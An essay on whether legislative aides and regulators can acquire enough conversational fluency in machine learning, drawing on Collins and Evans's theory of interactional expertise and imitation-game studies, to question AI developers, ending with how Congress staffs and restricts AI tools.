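# Can government staff learn enough machine learning to question AI developers?

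## What is interactional expertise?

Legislators' aides, regulators and diplomats now make decisions about artificial intelligence, but few of them have trained or tested an AI model. They depend on a system's developer for most of what they know about it. According to *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it, and who often work for the major suppliers or have ties to them. When a company's representative tells an official that a new model is safe and that the company's own tests support this, the official has to decide what to ask next.

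To ask a good follow-up question, a person draws on what sociologists of science call *interactional expertise*, a command of a field's spoken language that is enough to discuss and judge technical matters without doing the work. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans, both of Cardiff University, proposed classifying people by what they can do with a technical subject, regardless of their certificates. They argued that governments have to choose their experts while specialists still disagree, because politics moves faster than scientific agreement. They began with an example from their own field. A sociologist who goes to study a group of physicists arrives with no expertise in physics, but may acquire interactional expertise after spending enough time with them. Doing the work takes *contributory expertise*, which in AI means being able, for example,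 to train a model or to design and run a test for one.

People with contributory expertise normally have interactional expertise too, because newcomers have to learn a field's language to learn its work. The distinction matters for people who have only the language. Collins (2016) pointed out in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that peer reviewers are often in this position, because they have rarely practised the exact techniques they are judging. Many managers of large technical projects are also in this position.

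The 2002 paper defined interactional expertise loosely, as enough to "interact interestingly with participants" and write a sociological analysis. Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy proposed to build on this definition to bring more citizens into technical decisions. Collins and Evans (2015) replied in *Expertise Revisited I* that the result would be an "interactional expertise lite", open to anyone with strong opinions. Their test case was the parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. These parents cared deeply and followed the subject closely, but they took no part in the specialists' conversation, so they could not tell a paper that specialists credited from one that they had dismissed. The stricter reading, which requires taking part in that conversation, is more useful for government, because an official can interact interestingly with an engineer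 after a two-day course on machine learning.

### Why reading falls short

Collins and Evans rank several kinds of knowledge below interactional expertise in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007; reviewed in Physics World's *Spot the physicist*). Beer-mat knowledge is a fact or slogan that can win a point in a pub quiz but can't guide action. Popular understanding comes from serious journalism and popular books, and is good enough where the science is settled. Primary source knowledge comes from reading research papers without contact with the people who wrote them.

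Collins does not think that reading research papers, however diligently, is enough for interactional expertise, because papers leave out *tacit knowledge*, what practitioners know but do not write down. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) credits the idea to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. Collins came to it by studying how laboratories learned to build one type of laser. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the scientific networks through which they learned, and as he recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A*, anybody who tried to build the laser from written articles failed. They made something that looked like a laser but did not work. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor about the size of a car battery, which a sensible person would put on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, which gave it too much inductance (a resistance to sudden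 changes of current) for the laser to fire. People who had visited a working laboratory hung the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode, as they had seen it done there, and they could get this right without understanding why it mattered.

Machine-learning researchers also routinely leave implementation details out of their papers because they write for peers, not for someone trying to repeat the work, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Papers Don't Tell You*. A paper may omit how the team adapted code from an earlier project, how it scheduled the training, or the subfield's usual way of preparing the data. Li and colleagues built a software agent that recovers some of this by studying the code of related papers and running its own attempts. Across 40 recent papers, its versions showed an average performance gap of about 10 per cent against the official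 code. So a patient outsider can learn a fair amount of what machine-learning researchers leave unsaid by studying their code. This does not help with a developer's private model, whose code the outsider never sees.

For an official, the more important tacit knowledge is a sense of which results the specialists believe. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) retell how Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a university physics professor attacked the standard design of their detectors. An outsider would have found the paper competent, and one of the physicists granted that "this man knows how to write a scientific paper". The group still declined to follow it up because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the journal's contributors mostly cited one another, something about the style was off, and they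 recognised an outdated kind of attack on relativity.

President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa made this mistake when he read some scientific papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT and decided to bar it from the public health service, where doctors would have used it to reduce the transmission of HIV from mothers to their babies. Mainstream scientists accepted that the drug worked. In a study in Cardiff University's *Publications*, Martin Weinel classes what Mbeki learned from the papers as primary source knowledge, and attributes tragic consequences for tens of thousands of babies to the standing it gave a few maverick scientists.

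Collins and Thorne doubt that an official could get the specialists' opinion from a chatbot, because the important judgements form in conversation among small groups of people who trust each other, and language models learn mostly from text. They allow that a model might happen to reach similar judgements through patterns in what physicists publish and cite. That would work better for an old dispute than for a result from last month.

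People with none of this knowledge can still ask whether a claim is consistent with what the speaker said before, whether it is suspiciously convenient for them, and whether they have made unreliable claims in the past. Collins and Evans call this ability discrimination. Officials should certainly use it to decide when to be suspicious of developers, but it won't help them work out what might be wrong with a test.

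### Language without practice

Collins and Evans start from the view, drawn from the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Peter Winch, that a group's way of talking and its way of acting develop together. There would be no language of tennis if nobody played tennis. Under the *separation principle*, a group needs both the practice and the language to sustain its understanding, but an individual member may gain that understanding from the language alone. A person may therefore understand tennis without having played it.

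Collins gives the example of a person who has been blind and in a wheelchair from birth, and who spends years talking about tennis with tennis players. He claims this person could in principle understand the game as well as someone who had played it all their life. He presents this as a bold conjecture, and other philosophers dispute it. The person would gain the ability to talk about tennis and judge it, but not to play it.

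A more practical argument comes from how specialists divide their work. In gravitational-wave physics, each newcomer learns one or two narrow crafts, such as designing the suspensions for mirrors, and picks up the rest of the field by talking to colleagues. A mirror specialist therefore understands most of the field in the same way as a well-immersed outsider, who lacks only that one craft. Collins also noticed that people on committees making technical decisions, including high-level ones at the US National Science Foundation, report and argue about the results of calculations and experiments without doing any in the meeting.

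This is the best reason to think that an official could hold their own among specialists, though Collins has since qualified it. Collins and Thorne concede that even after some 45 years among the physicists, Collins lacked the apprenticeship in physics as a whole that they had all served before specialising. An official who comes to AI from law or party politics starts with the same gap.

People acquire the language through *immersion*, which means sustained conversation with members of the specialist community. Collins spent roughly ten intense years on this from the mid-1990s, going to most of the field's conferences around the world and emailing its members continually. By the end of the 1990s he was talking technical physics with them. Ordinary fieldworkers get a year or two. Collins and Evans set no minimum time, but they want anyone who claims interactional expertise to state how long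 they spent, and with whom.

### An argument about noise

The best record of what such fluency can do is an argument that Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to detect gravitational waves. LIGO uses interferometers, instruments that send laser light down two long arms and compare the returning beams for minute changes in the arms' length. When Barish arrived in 1994, the team had a prototype with arms 40 metres long. The real machines would have 4-kilometre arms and cost about $100 million. Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, thought that nobody could build them with confidence before doing more basic research on noise, the disturbances that can hide a signal. Collins put Spero's case to Barish.

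Barish answered that LIGO's longer arms would give it the sensitivity it needed. The prototype had already reached about 10⁻¹⁹, and LIGO needed 10⁻²¹. Its arms would be a hundred times longer than the prototype's, which alone would supply the missing factor of a hundred. The team only had to hold noise to a level it had already achieved, over a longer distance, and Barish called that engineering. Perhaps a factor of two in the prototype's noise was still unexplained, but nothing close to a factor of twenty.

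At this point in his annotated transcript, Collins addresses the reader. He writes that anyone who has understood his account of the physics can follow Barish's argument, which seems decisive, and he asks what he should say next. A reader who cannot think of anything has less interactional expertise than Collins, however well they feel they have understood the physics.

Collins asked whether the prototype was using power recycling, which returns waste laser light to the instrument so that more of it circulates, when it achieved that figure. Barish said no. Collins then asked why the big machines would need it if length was all that they had to add. Barish explained that light comes in separate photons, which limits the precision of the measurement, and that the longer arms needed more light to reach the required limit. LIGO would therefore run in a configuration that the prototype team had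 not fully explored. Collins asked whether some noise could depend on the configuration, and Barish said, "Of course." He also agreed that power recycling could bring in noise that did not appear on the curve he was pointing to, but he called this "technical noise", which depended on how well the engineers bounced the light around. He said that this was boring, hard work, that the 40-metre team had not been very good at it, and that fundamental noise was different. When Collins cited Vogt's claim that unexpected noise appeared whenever anyone changed the configuration, Barish said that this noise was technical as well.

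Collins did all of this without any calculation. He knew that interferometers run in more than one configuration, that the prototype's configuration differed from the planned interferometer's, and that people inside the project had complained about the difference. He had learned this by spending years with physicists. As a result, the sweeping claim that no unknown noise stood in the way was narrowed to the claim that no unknown *fundamental* noise did. An official could use an answer like that. The parallel question for an AI developer would be whether the model it tested ran with the same tools, instructions and safeguards as the one it means to sell.

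However, Barish kept his main point, and Collins acknowledged this, calling his own objections fleabites. Barish would act on his judgement about the noise and had to take responsibility for it, while Collins's opinion had no practical consequences. (LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015, after an upgrade.) This is also a single conversation, which the questioner himself selected and annotated, so it shows what such questioning can achieve when it goes well.

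In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) argue that in many circumstances a person with only interactional expertise should not exercise the power that goes with a specialist's responsibility. This rule is harder to apply to officials, because they do have power. Collins had imagined such a case, in which strong gravitational waves, combined with living near a power line, caused cancer. For the purposes of physics, physicists would be right to conclude that such strong waves almost certainly do not exist and to look no further, but a health minister might still reasonably act on the small remaining chance. Collins and colleagues therefore separate the technical phase of a decision, which belongs to the specialists, from the political phase, in which a government may decline the specialists' advice so long as it does not misreport it. Interactional expertise is most valuable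 where the two phases meet. Scientists discount their smaller uncertainties in order to get on with their work, and it takes a questioner fluent in the field to raise them again when lives depend on them.

### The imitation game

Collins and Evans test for this fluency with an *imitation game*, adapted from Alan Turing's. A judge from a particular group questions a member of the group and a non-member posing as one, and tries to tell which is which. The judge can rely only on their answers, so the game tests command of the language, not practical skill.

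When Collins played, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and a go-between relayed the emails to conceal who was writing. Another physicist answered the same questions. Nine more read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins, and he passed. The organisers had made the test easier for him by banning mathematics and personal questions, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and by editing the answers to remove signs of style. Evans and Collins have since run hundreds of games to compare whole groups, such as how well blind people pass as sighted and sighted people as blind, but a group's pass rate is weak evidence about any one member.

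A person can have interactional expertise without passing such a test, and few people will ever take one. Collins and Evans instead recommend asking oneself whether one could pass, in principle, if the judge asked only about technical substance. The answer will usually be no, but it is useful to work out which questions one would fail and whether those failures matter for the job. A further difficulty for officials is that the game rewards good answers, while their job is to ask good questions. Collins's argument with Barish is a closer model of that job than his game was.

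### Three routes into government

Governments can get technical knowledge by training their officials, borrowing practitioners, or hiring them. People often confuse these approaches, partly because they use the same words for all three. For example, *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) recommends fellowships for policymakers and for students who want careers in AI governance, and points to AI Safety Asia, an organisation that teaches civil servants the fundamentals. These programmes are for current or future officials, whereas a *technical fellowship* places a scientist or engineer in a government office for a fixed term.

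Officials can acquire some degree of interactional expertise by talking with researchers. That degree is called *fluency*, and full interactional expertise is its upper end. Courses and reading lists can give them popular understanding or primary source knowledge, but only conversation takes them further. They also have to choose which researchers to talk with. According to a review of *Rethinking Expertise* in American Scientist, the book's scheme makes sense when one specialty is unquestionably the relevant one, but fits less well when several are in contention. That is a fair worry about AI, because whether a model is safe can be a question for machine learning, computer security or biology, depending on the danger. An official who is fluent with one of these communities may absorb its view of the others.

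Practitioners on loan bring contributory expertise in whatever they did before. If they trained or tested AI models, that expertise fits the job well, at least until it goes out of date. Otherwise they bring *referred expertise*, which is expertise from one field used to judge another, as when a physicist manages a biology project. Collins and Evans developed the idea to explain how managers can lead scientists whose work they have never done, because they know from their own field what it is to make a contribution. Collins, Evans and Weinel later added that a person needs at least interactional expertise in a new field to apply technical skill from an old one. So a physicist on loan to a legislator's office has to learn about AI by talking to people, like everybody else there. Even without interactional expertise in AI, the physicist has a feel for scientists, such as a sense of when someone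 who champions one approach and insists that its rivals will never work is overselling.

When a government employs practitioners to run tests, they keep doing the work, so their contributory expertise stays current and the government can check some claims itself instead of asking about them. This is the hardest route to staff. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names fixed pay scales and slow hiring as likely obstacles. The paper favours handing oversight to competing private bodies, but acknowledges that any organisation governing AI would find such people hard to hire.

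The separation principle gives a reason not to rely on one route alone. A language of AI testing exists only because some people test AI, and Collins and Evans suspect that a person's command of such a language declines without regular contact with those who do the work. Officials who learn by talking therefore need practitioners to talk to. If the government neither borrows nor employs any, the easiest to reach will often be the developers' own staff.

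## How is fluency in a technical field acquired, tested and lost?

If officials need practitioners to talk to, it matters how much conversation they need to become fluent and how long their fluency lasts without it. *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* (Plaisance and Kennedy, 2014) summarises Collins and Evans's account of how a learner progresses. A newcomer starts by asking interview questions, moves on to discussion and eventually converses easily. Along the way, the specialists become willing to talk about how they do their science and to consider the newcomer's criticisms seriously. Eventually they grow curious about what the newcomer knows, because he or she can tell them what other specialists are thinking. Officials could use this as a rough gauge. An official has made progress when a developer's engineer starts asking, out of interest and not just politeness, how other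 people in the field see a testing problem.

### What the imitation games found

In 2004, Collins and Evans began using imitation games to look for interactional expertise, with colour-blind people and with people who lack perfect pitch (the ability to name a musical note on hearing it). In the colour game, colour-blind people tried to pass as people with ordinary colour vision, and a judge with ordinary colour vision questioned them. Collins said in a Scientific American interview, *Scientists Know Better Than You*, that the judges could not tell the difference. People without perfect pitch could not pass as having it. According to Cardiff University's summary of the experiments, the results differed because colour-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about colour, whereas few of us have spent much time with the rare people who have perfect pitch. Neither group had the ability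 it claimed, so the comparison does seem to isolate the effect of conversation.

Blind people were a harder case. The three players sat apart and exchanged text messages, and a judge typically asked six to eight questions. According to Cardiff University's *Masquerade* (2013), blind people passed as sighted about 80 per cent of the time, while sighted people passed as blind only about 15 per cent of the time. *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) quotes an exchange in which a sighted judge asked how accurately a person could tell whether a tennis ball had touched the line or landed a millimetre or two outside. The blind player replied that tennis players are often badly placed to judge, and that even a line judge could not see a difference of one millimetre. The blind players had lost their sight in early childhood, so the organisers told the judges to ask only about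 adult life.

Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, got less clear-cut results with a different design. They noted that the earlier study's analysis treated each result as independent, even though some people had played several roles. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe aloud how they would cross a road at traffic lights, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges read the 32 transcripts one at a time and said whether each was genuine. On a scale where zero means guessing, blind judges scored 0.94 at telling real blind people from sighted pretenders, and ordinary sighted judges scored 0.44, which fits the earlier pattern. But the sighted judges scored 0.67 at detecting blind people who were pretending to be sighted. Based on the earlier games, the researchers had expected them to do no better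 than chance.

The judges included 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around and had done so for 13 years on average. They are the closest parallel in this research to officials who deal with engineers for a living. They scored 0.68 at spotting sighted people who pretended to be blind, somewhat better than the other sighted judges, but the difference was not statistically significant. The judges could not ask follow-up questions, which may have removed the specialists' advantage. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that years of professional dealings with a group are enough to teach its way of thinking.

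### Collins among the physicists

Collins took his own test after nearly a decade of intense contact with gravitational-wave physicists. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that nine physicists compared his answers to seven questions with a real physicist's. Seven could not tell which was which, and two thought that Collins was the physicist. He told Scientific American that some of the questions were new to him and gave him a fright, but that he found he could work out the answers. That is better evidence of understanding than repeating remembered phrases would be. Plaisance and Kennedy point out that Evans, who knew a lot about the subject but had not spent time among the physicists, could not pass.

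The organisers banned mathematics from the test Collins passed, so his result does not show whether he could have spotted a mistake in a calculation. He has argued that this matters less than people suppose. In another paper, which Cardiff University summarises, he read a passage of physics without working through the mathematics and then again with it, and asked physicists how closely they had followed the mathematics in the last paper they read. He concluded that a physicist can understand a good deal without the mathematics, so long as others in the field can do it. Officials may be less able to skip the mathematics, because a developer's claim that a model is safe often rests on statistics, such as how many times the company ran a test and how much the results varied. An official who can't follow the statistics has to find somebody who can.

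The test also ran by email, which gave Collins time to think, whereas an official in a meeting has a few seconds. Editing removed signs of style, so the judges had to focus on the substance of the answers. The result therefore shows that his technical content was good enough, but not that physicists would have taken him for a colleague in conversation.

In 2015 Collins tried again with eight new questions and more people. Three gravitational-wave physicists, Collins himself, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same university department, and two social scientists who knew his work answered them. Several groups then marked the shuffled answers, giving each from one point ("does not know GW physics") to four, so the maximum score was 32.

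| Who answered | Marks from four other gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from two other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

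The physicists gave Collins marks close to those of their own colleagues and well above the astronomers'. The astronomer who did best told him that the answers came from seminars, papers read for peer review and policy committees, and semi-popular articles. Few officials will prepare that well, and this person also had a career in experimental astronomy to build on. Yet the astronomers' average was only just above the mark for "unconvincing".

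The two social scientists who did not know the field scored everyone between 17 and 20, so they barely distinguished real physicists from impostors. Two physicists from another university, who worked on optics and particles, did little better, and one of them marked almost at random. An official with no background in machine learning who listens to two confident engineers disagree is in the same position as the social scientists.

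The marks from the social scientists who knew Collins's work are more encouraging. Their own answers did not convince the physicists, but they ranked the four groups in nearly the same order as the physicists did. Perhaps it is easier to recognise a good answer than to give one. That would help officials, since most of their job is recognising good answers. There were only two of these markers, though, and they were unusually familiar with this kind of test.

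### Is talk enough?

Collins and Evans's boldest claim, the *strong interactional hypothesis*, is that a person who has only the language of a field can, in principle, become so fluent that no test of language alone could tell them from a practitioner. They offer it as a conjecture in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, a claim for researchers to try to refute. They did not really believe it when they began the games with blind people. They wanted to find where it failed, and were surprised when it held.

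The hypothesis that people can become fluent in a technical field through conversation alone is hard to prove or refute. Almost everyone who talks at length with specialists also watches them work, so a person who passes a test of fluency may have learned from more than talk. If a person fails, defenders of the hypothesis can say that he or she may not have had enough conversation. Plaisance and Kennedy ask how one could choose people to test without arguing in a circle.

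The early evidence was also weak. The hypothesis grew out of an argument over whether a computer would need a body to be intelligent. In that argument, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat cited the neurologist Oliver Sacks's account of Madeleine, a woman who was almost totally disabled from birth yet spoke fluently. Collins and Evans concede that Sacks had other purposes in mind and is not a reliable source on the point. They also now think the hypothesis needs some modification, because certain conditions present from birth affect early brain development.

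Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former doctoral student of Collins and Evans, and his co-author Lima object to the whole idea of interactional expertise. As Collins and Evans report the critique, Ribeiro and Lima hold that deep understanding has to rest on practice, and that how well people understand a craft depends on how close they got to it. They say there is "not a single example" of interactional expertise acquired through talk alone. Ribeiro had studied three interpreters who spent more than 30 years helping a Japanese steel company transfer its technology to a Brazilian one. The interpreters had to understand steel-making to do the job, but according to Cardiff University's summary, they also spent a great deal of time physically close to the work. Ribeiro has observed that Collins, too, was close to the physicists' work.

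Collins and Evans reply that being near the work speeds up learning but is not necessary for it. They say that a visitor to a gravitational-wave detector sees miles of concrete covers, some large steel tubes, and a control room full of displays, most of which Collins himself does not understand. His visits were valuable mainly because he met people there and had something to chat to them about afterwards.

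They describe one exception, at TAMA, a small detector in Tokyo that suffered from unexplained noise. Many physicists blamed stray light bouncing off the inside of the tube that carried the laser beam. Collins's host told him this was wrong, because knocking or shaking the tube had no effect on the output. Collins later repeated this to Gary Sanders, the project manager of LIGO, who had blamed stray light, and Sanders changed his mind. Collins can't remember whether he shook the tube himself, and Sanders certainly did not, but the argument didn't depend on either of them having done so.

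This is a good reply to the claim that people must always see a thing to understand it, but Sanders managed a project that built such machines and knew what a shaken tube would mean. The games with blind people are stronger evidence, though those players had also been able to see for a few years.

The dispute matters little for officials. Collins and Evans themselves say that a fieldworker who gets the chance to join in the work would be a fool to refuse, and machine learning is easier to join in with than most sciences. A legislator's aide can run a small model on a published test using a laptop. In an afternoon, the aide can see how much rewording the questions can change the result, which is useful to know before a developer quotes a score.

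### How strict should the standard be?

Plaisance and Kennedy think that passing for a specialist is the wrong standard. They cite the AIDS activists of the 1980s and 1990s, who learned the language of medical research by spending time with researchers. The activists questioned the rule that a drug must be proven safe before doctors may prescribe it. They argued that for patients with a fatal disease and no other treatment, an experimental drug with bad side effects could be less harmful than nothing. Researchers changed their testing procedures as a result. The activists were valuable because they saw the problem differently, but Plaisance and Kennedy suspect they would have failed an imitation game, because they criticized the medical establishment and did not talk like people with academic training.

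The philosophers Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, objected that Collins's category grouped activists, journalists and some science administrators together, which risked making it worthless. They suggested looking instead for conversations that lead both sides to rethink an assumption.

This seems a better standard for officials than Collins's game, since a Senate aide doesn't need to pass for an engineer. But the activists met it through immersion, which Plaisance and Kennedy also consider important. So they disagree with Collins more about how to test fluency than about how to acquire it.

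Collins and Evans warn against an "interactional expertise lite". They worry that without an exam, people who accept degrees of expertise will soon accept very small ones. They therefore require a person with interactional expertise to know, without anyone explaining it, which publications the specialists believe. Joseph Weber was a pioneer of gravitational-wave research, but other physicists had come to reject his early claims to have detected the waves. In 1996 he published a paper that linked those claims to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that only Collins himself had read it. The paper looked respectable, but Weber's reputation had fallen so far that his colleagues did not bother to read it.

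Four years earlier, Weber had written to his representatives in Congress that his new theory made the much more expensive interferometers a waste of money. The physicists easily dismissed this, but Collins asks how an outsider with a decision to make could have judged it. He thinks that in a democracy such people have to rely on the opinion of the mainstream scientific institutions. This advice is awkward for AI because developers employ so many of the leading researchers that mainstream opinion is partly their own.

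### Six weeks, a year and a decade

Collins and Evans also say that ordinary classroom teaching does not count as immersion. In their view, a teaching assistant may be an expert in science as teachers present it in classrooms, but not in science at the research frontier. By the same reasoning, a course on AI for congressional staff would make them fluent in AI as lecturers explain it to them, but not in AI research.

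By a rough estimate based on assumed timetables, a six-week course provides about one per cent of the contact that Collins had before he became fluent. A course that meets for two hours a week gives 12 hours of contact over the six weeks, and in many of those hours the lecturer does most of the talking. In his intense years Collins often took more than half a dozen flights a year to the physicists' meetings. Seven five-day trips a year, with eight hours of company a day, would come to 280 hours. He was talking technical physics by the end of the 1990s, perhaps four years in, after what would be about 1,100 hours. The ten years would come to 2,800 hours. These totals leave out his constant emails.

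A one-year technical fellowship is harder to assess because the time a fellow spends with AI researchers depends on where the fellow works. A scientist from another field who joins a legislator's office spends the year mostly with other aides. Three hours a week with AI researchers would add up to about 150 hours over the year, and reaching 1,100 hours at that rate would take more than seven years. If the same person joined a team that tests models and spent half of each working week talking with them, the year would provide nearly 1,000 hours. Where a fellow works may therefore matter more than how long the fellowship lasts.

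Hours are a crude measure, and nobody knows whether machine learning takes as long to pick up as gravitational-wave physics. But Collins's early career suggests that scattered meetings are not enough. He held eight interviews with the physicists in 1972, which led to a well-known paper, and 14 more in 1975 and 1976. Yet he dates his fluency to the years of constant contact two decades later. An aide working on an AI bill might hold about as many meetings and feel well informed without being fluent.

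A short course can still be worth the time. It gives officials the vocabulary to start a conversation and, if practising researchers teach it, someone to call afterwards. Monthly phone calls over two years do more for an official's fluency than the 12 hours of lectures that led to them.

### How fluency fades

Collins saw much less of the physicists after the mid-2000s, and in the few years before the 2015 test he went to about one meeting a year. His score of 25 seems good, but he believes his fluency had eroded a good deal by then. As the table shows, he gave himself 28 and the real physicists only 23. When he reviewed his low marks, he found two answers he had failed to understand because he had lost touch.

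One of them was about why a detector would be built underground. Collins thought the main reason was to escape the tiny changes in gravity that occur when wind alters the density of the air, and that a shallow depth would do. He was so sure of this that he thought the physicists were wrong. His account had been correct ten years before, but the physicists had since found that this effect was small and that the serious trouble came from minute ripples in the ground, which would require a much deeper site. He had no sign that he was out of date. An official whose knowledge is out of date in this way will not feel ignorant, and may well lecture an engineer on a problem that the field has since redefined.

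Collins could have filled most of these technical gaps with a short conversation. He most missed knowing the people. When physicists first saw the signal that turned out to be a gravitational wave, he saved 104 of their emails from two days of discussion. They came from 45 people, of whom he roughly knew 20. A few years earlier he would have known perhaps 40. Without knowing the sender, he could not tell how seriously to take a message. When he told one physicist that he had found an argument very weird, the physicist replied that it was perhaps not so weird considering who had made it. Collins did not know the person, so he missed the joke. He says this kind of knowledge takes years to rebuild.

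Gravitational-wave physics changed slowly enough for Collins to stay broadly competent through several years of little contact with the field. In machine learning, methods and models change within months. When a researcher leaves a developer for a two-year government post, their technical knowledge will probably go out of date first, but a few calls to former colleagues can update it. Their knowledge of which teams test carefully, or whose results colleagues quietly ignore, may last longer, but it will also become outdated as people change jobs and newcomers arrive, and reading papers won't restore it. The researcher should therefore put regular conversation with working researchers ahead of keeping up with the literature.

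Practitioners who lose touch with their field can do harm because they keep their credentials. Collins and Evans give the example of Peter Duesberg and the Nobel laureate Kary Mullis, whose outdated expertise contributed to President Mbeki's decision on AZT.

We can only guess how well AI policy staff would do on a test of this kind. Arsal and colleagues' 2021 list of uses of the imitation game covers gender, national identity, religion, sexuality and how well health workers understand their patients, but not policy staff. Such a test would not be hard to set up. Cardiff University has suggested using the game to find out whether managers understand what goes on in their organisations, and whether internships teach people anything. A fellowship programme could use it to test its fellows at the start and end of the year. To match the job, it could also give officials a mix of answers from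 machine-learning researchers and well-read outsiders, and see whether they can tell which is which.

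## Who advises legislators on AI, and what technical knowledge do they have?

A member of the US Congress who questions an AI developer at a hearing depends on two groups of staff. Committee staff work for the committee that holds the hearing and usually know the committee's subject well. Personal office staff work for one member, and each of them covers several subjects. According to *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...* (Irwin, 2026), technical knowledge usually starts with the committee staff, who prepare briefings for the committee's members. A personal aide then interprets the briefing and adjusts it to the member's priorities.

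A good question can lose its point between the committee aide who thinks of it and the member who asks it. Suppose a committee aide notices that a developer tested its model with different safeguards from those in the version on sale. The member's personal aide may cut this to one line, which the member reads aloud. If the developer's witness replies that the difference is a technicality, the member has to judge that answer within seconds, as Collins did with Barish's, but without Collins's years among the specialists. The committee aide understands the issue best but can do little more than pass the member a note.

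Irwin reported in October 2026 that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ an aide who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, plans to be the first, with a fellow who will join his staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027. He told Irwin that every other office has someone who deals with AI, but that "it's one of multiple things" that person handles. Moran needs his own adviser more than most members because his committees, which deal with tax, ethics and China, don't handle the main AI bills. The China committee has technology staff but can't send a bill to the floor.

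Irwin counted only people whom House members had recruited themselves, so the count leaves out the technical fellows that outside programmes place in their offices. Moran will also consider people with backgrounds in policy research or national security, so his new aide may never have trained or tested a model.

The majority party hires most committee staff. Democrats expect to take over the House in January 2027 and would then choose most of its few AI specialists. Any Republican aides who lost their jobs would take their contacts among AI researchers with them.

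### What the surveys measure

Surveys give only an indirect idea of what these aides know. A report on scientific expertise in Congress by the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, cited a 2016 survey in which 81 per cent of senior congressional aides called access to good nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24 per cent were "very satisfied" with what they had. The survey was done six years before ChatGPT, and an aide can be satisfied with poor advice. Collins was confident about underground detectors when his knowledge was ten years out of date, which is a reason to be wary of any survey that asks people to rate their own knowledge.

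*Building a 21st Century Congress*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, draws on consultations with more than 140 people, including former members of Congress, aides, scientists and lobbyists. It describes committee staff as the people who evaluate technical information and know which outside experts to call. The Congressional Research Service, which answers members' requests for background, was known for compiling research quickly. The report describes lobbyists as advocates who also train staff on technical topics. An aide may therefore learn a subject's vocabulary from a company with an interest in how Congress regulates it.

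The best recent evidence on what staff know about AI is anecdotal. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative staff in AI policy, says that aides keep coming to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other instructions. Hammond thinks that Congress as a whole lacks technical talent and that the shortage is worse on the right. He runs courses for these aides, so he has some reason to stress the gap, but he also meets more of them than most people do.

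None of this work tested aides on technical questions. The Brennan Center reports that only 2 per cent of congressional staff have doctorates, but this is a poor measure of how well they understand machine learning. Few doctorates are in that field, and an aide with no doctorate who talks to researchers every week may well understand it better than an aide with a doctorate in chemistry.

### Chatbots, but not agents

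Some lawmakers and aides now consult chatbots, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff. One Republican aide said that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the members' questions. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives. He compared it to talking to an expert, but said you can't know whether it is entirely correct. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's reply into the public summary of an amendment to a defence bill, including the time and the words "Claude responded".

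A chatbot can explain the vocabulary of AI testing to an aide who has nobody to ask. But Collins and Thorne doubt that it can pass on what specialists say to each other in private. The chatbots are also made by the companies that Congress wants to question. If an aide asks a chatbot to suggest witnesses, it will probably name people who publish a lot and miss an engineer who recently left a developer's testing team.

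The Senate allows its staff fewer AI tools than the House does. In March 2026 the Sergeant at Arms, whose office runs the Senate's computers, approved Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for use with official data. House staff may also use Claude. According to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*, the Senate had previously limited chatbots to research, evaluation and non-sensitive data. McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reported for NPR that Senate offices may not use any of the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI safety. The ban covers *agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

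Chen's *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (2026) says that Senate policy prohibits tools that can access internal drives, email and chats on their own. Chen's account is second-hand, but it fits the March memo reproduced in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*. In the memo, the Sergeant at Arms's technology office tells staff that Copilot does not search drives, email or chats on its own and sees only what a user puts into a prompt.

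Barring aides from using AI agents at work is a sensible precaution, since an agent that can read a senator's email could also leak it. But the restriction also applies to aides who are drafting rules for agents. An aide who has watched an agent misread an instruction and carry on will have a better idea of what to ask a developer about its tests. Testimony to the Senate Appropriations Committee on the 2027 budget includes plans to review agents and to evaluate models that would run on the Senate's own premises instead of in the cloud. Meanwhile, the Senate could let aides try agents on a few laptops that hold no Senate data.

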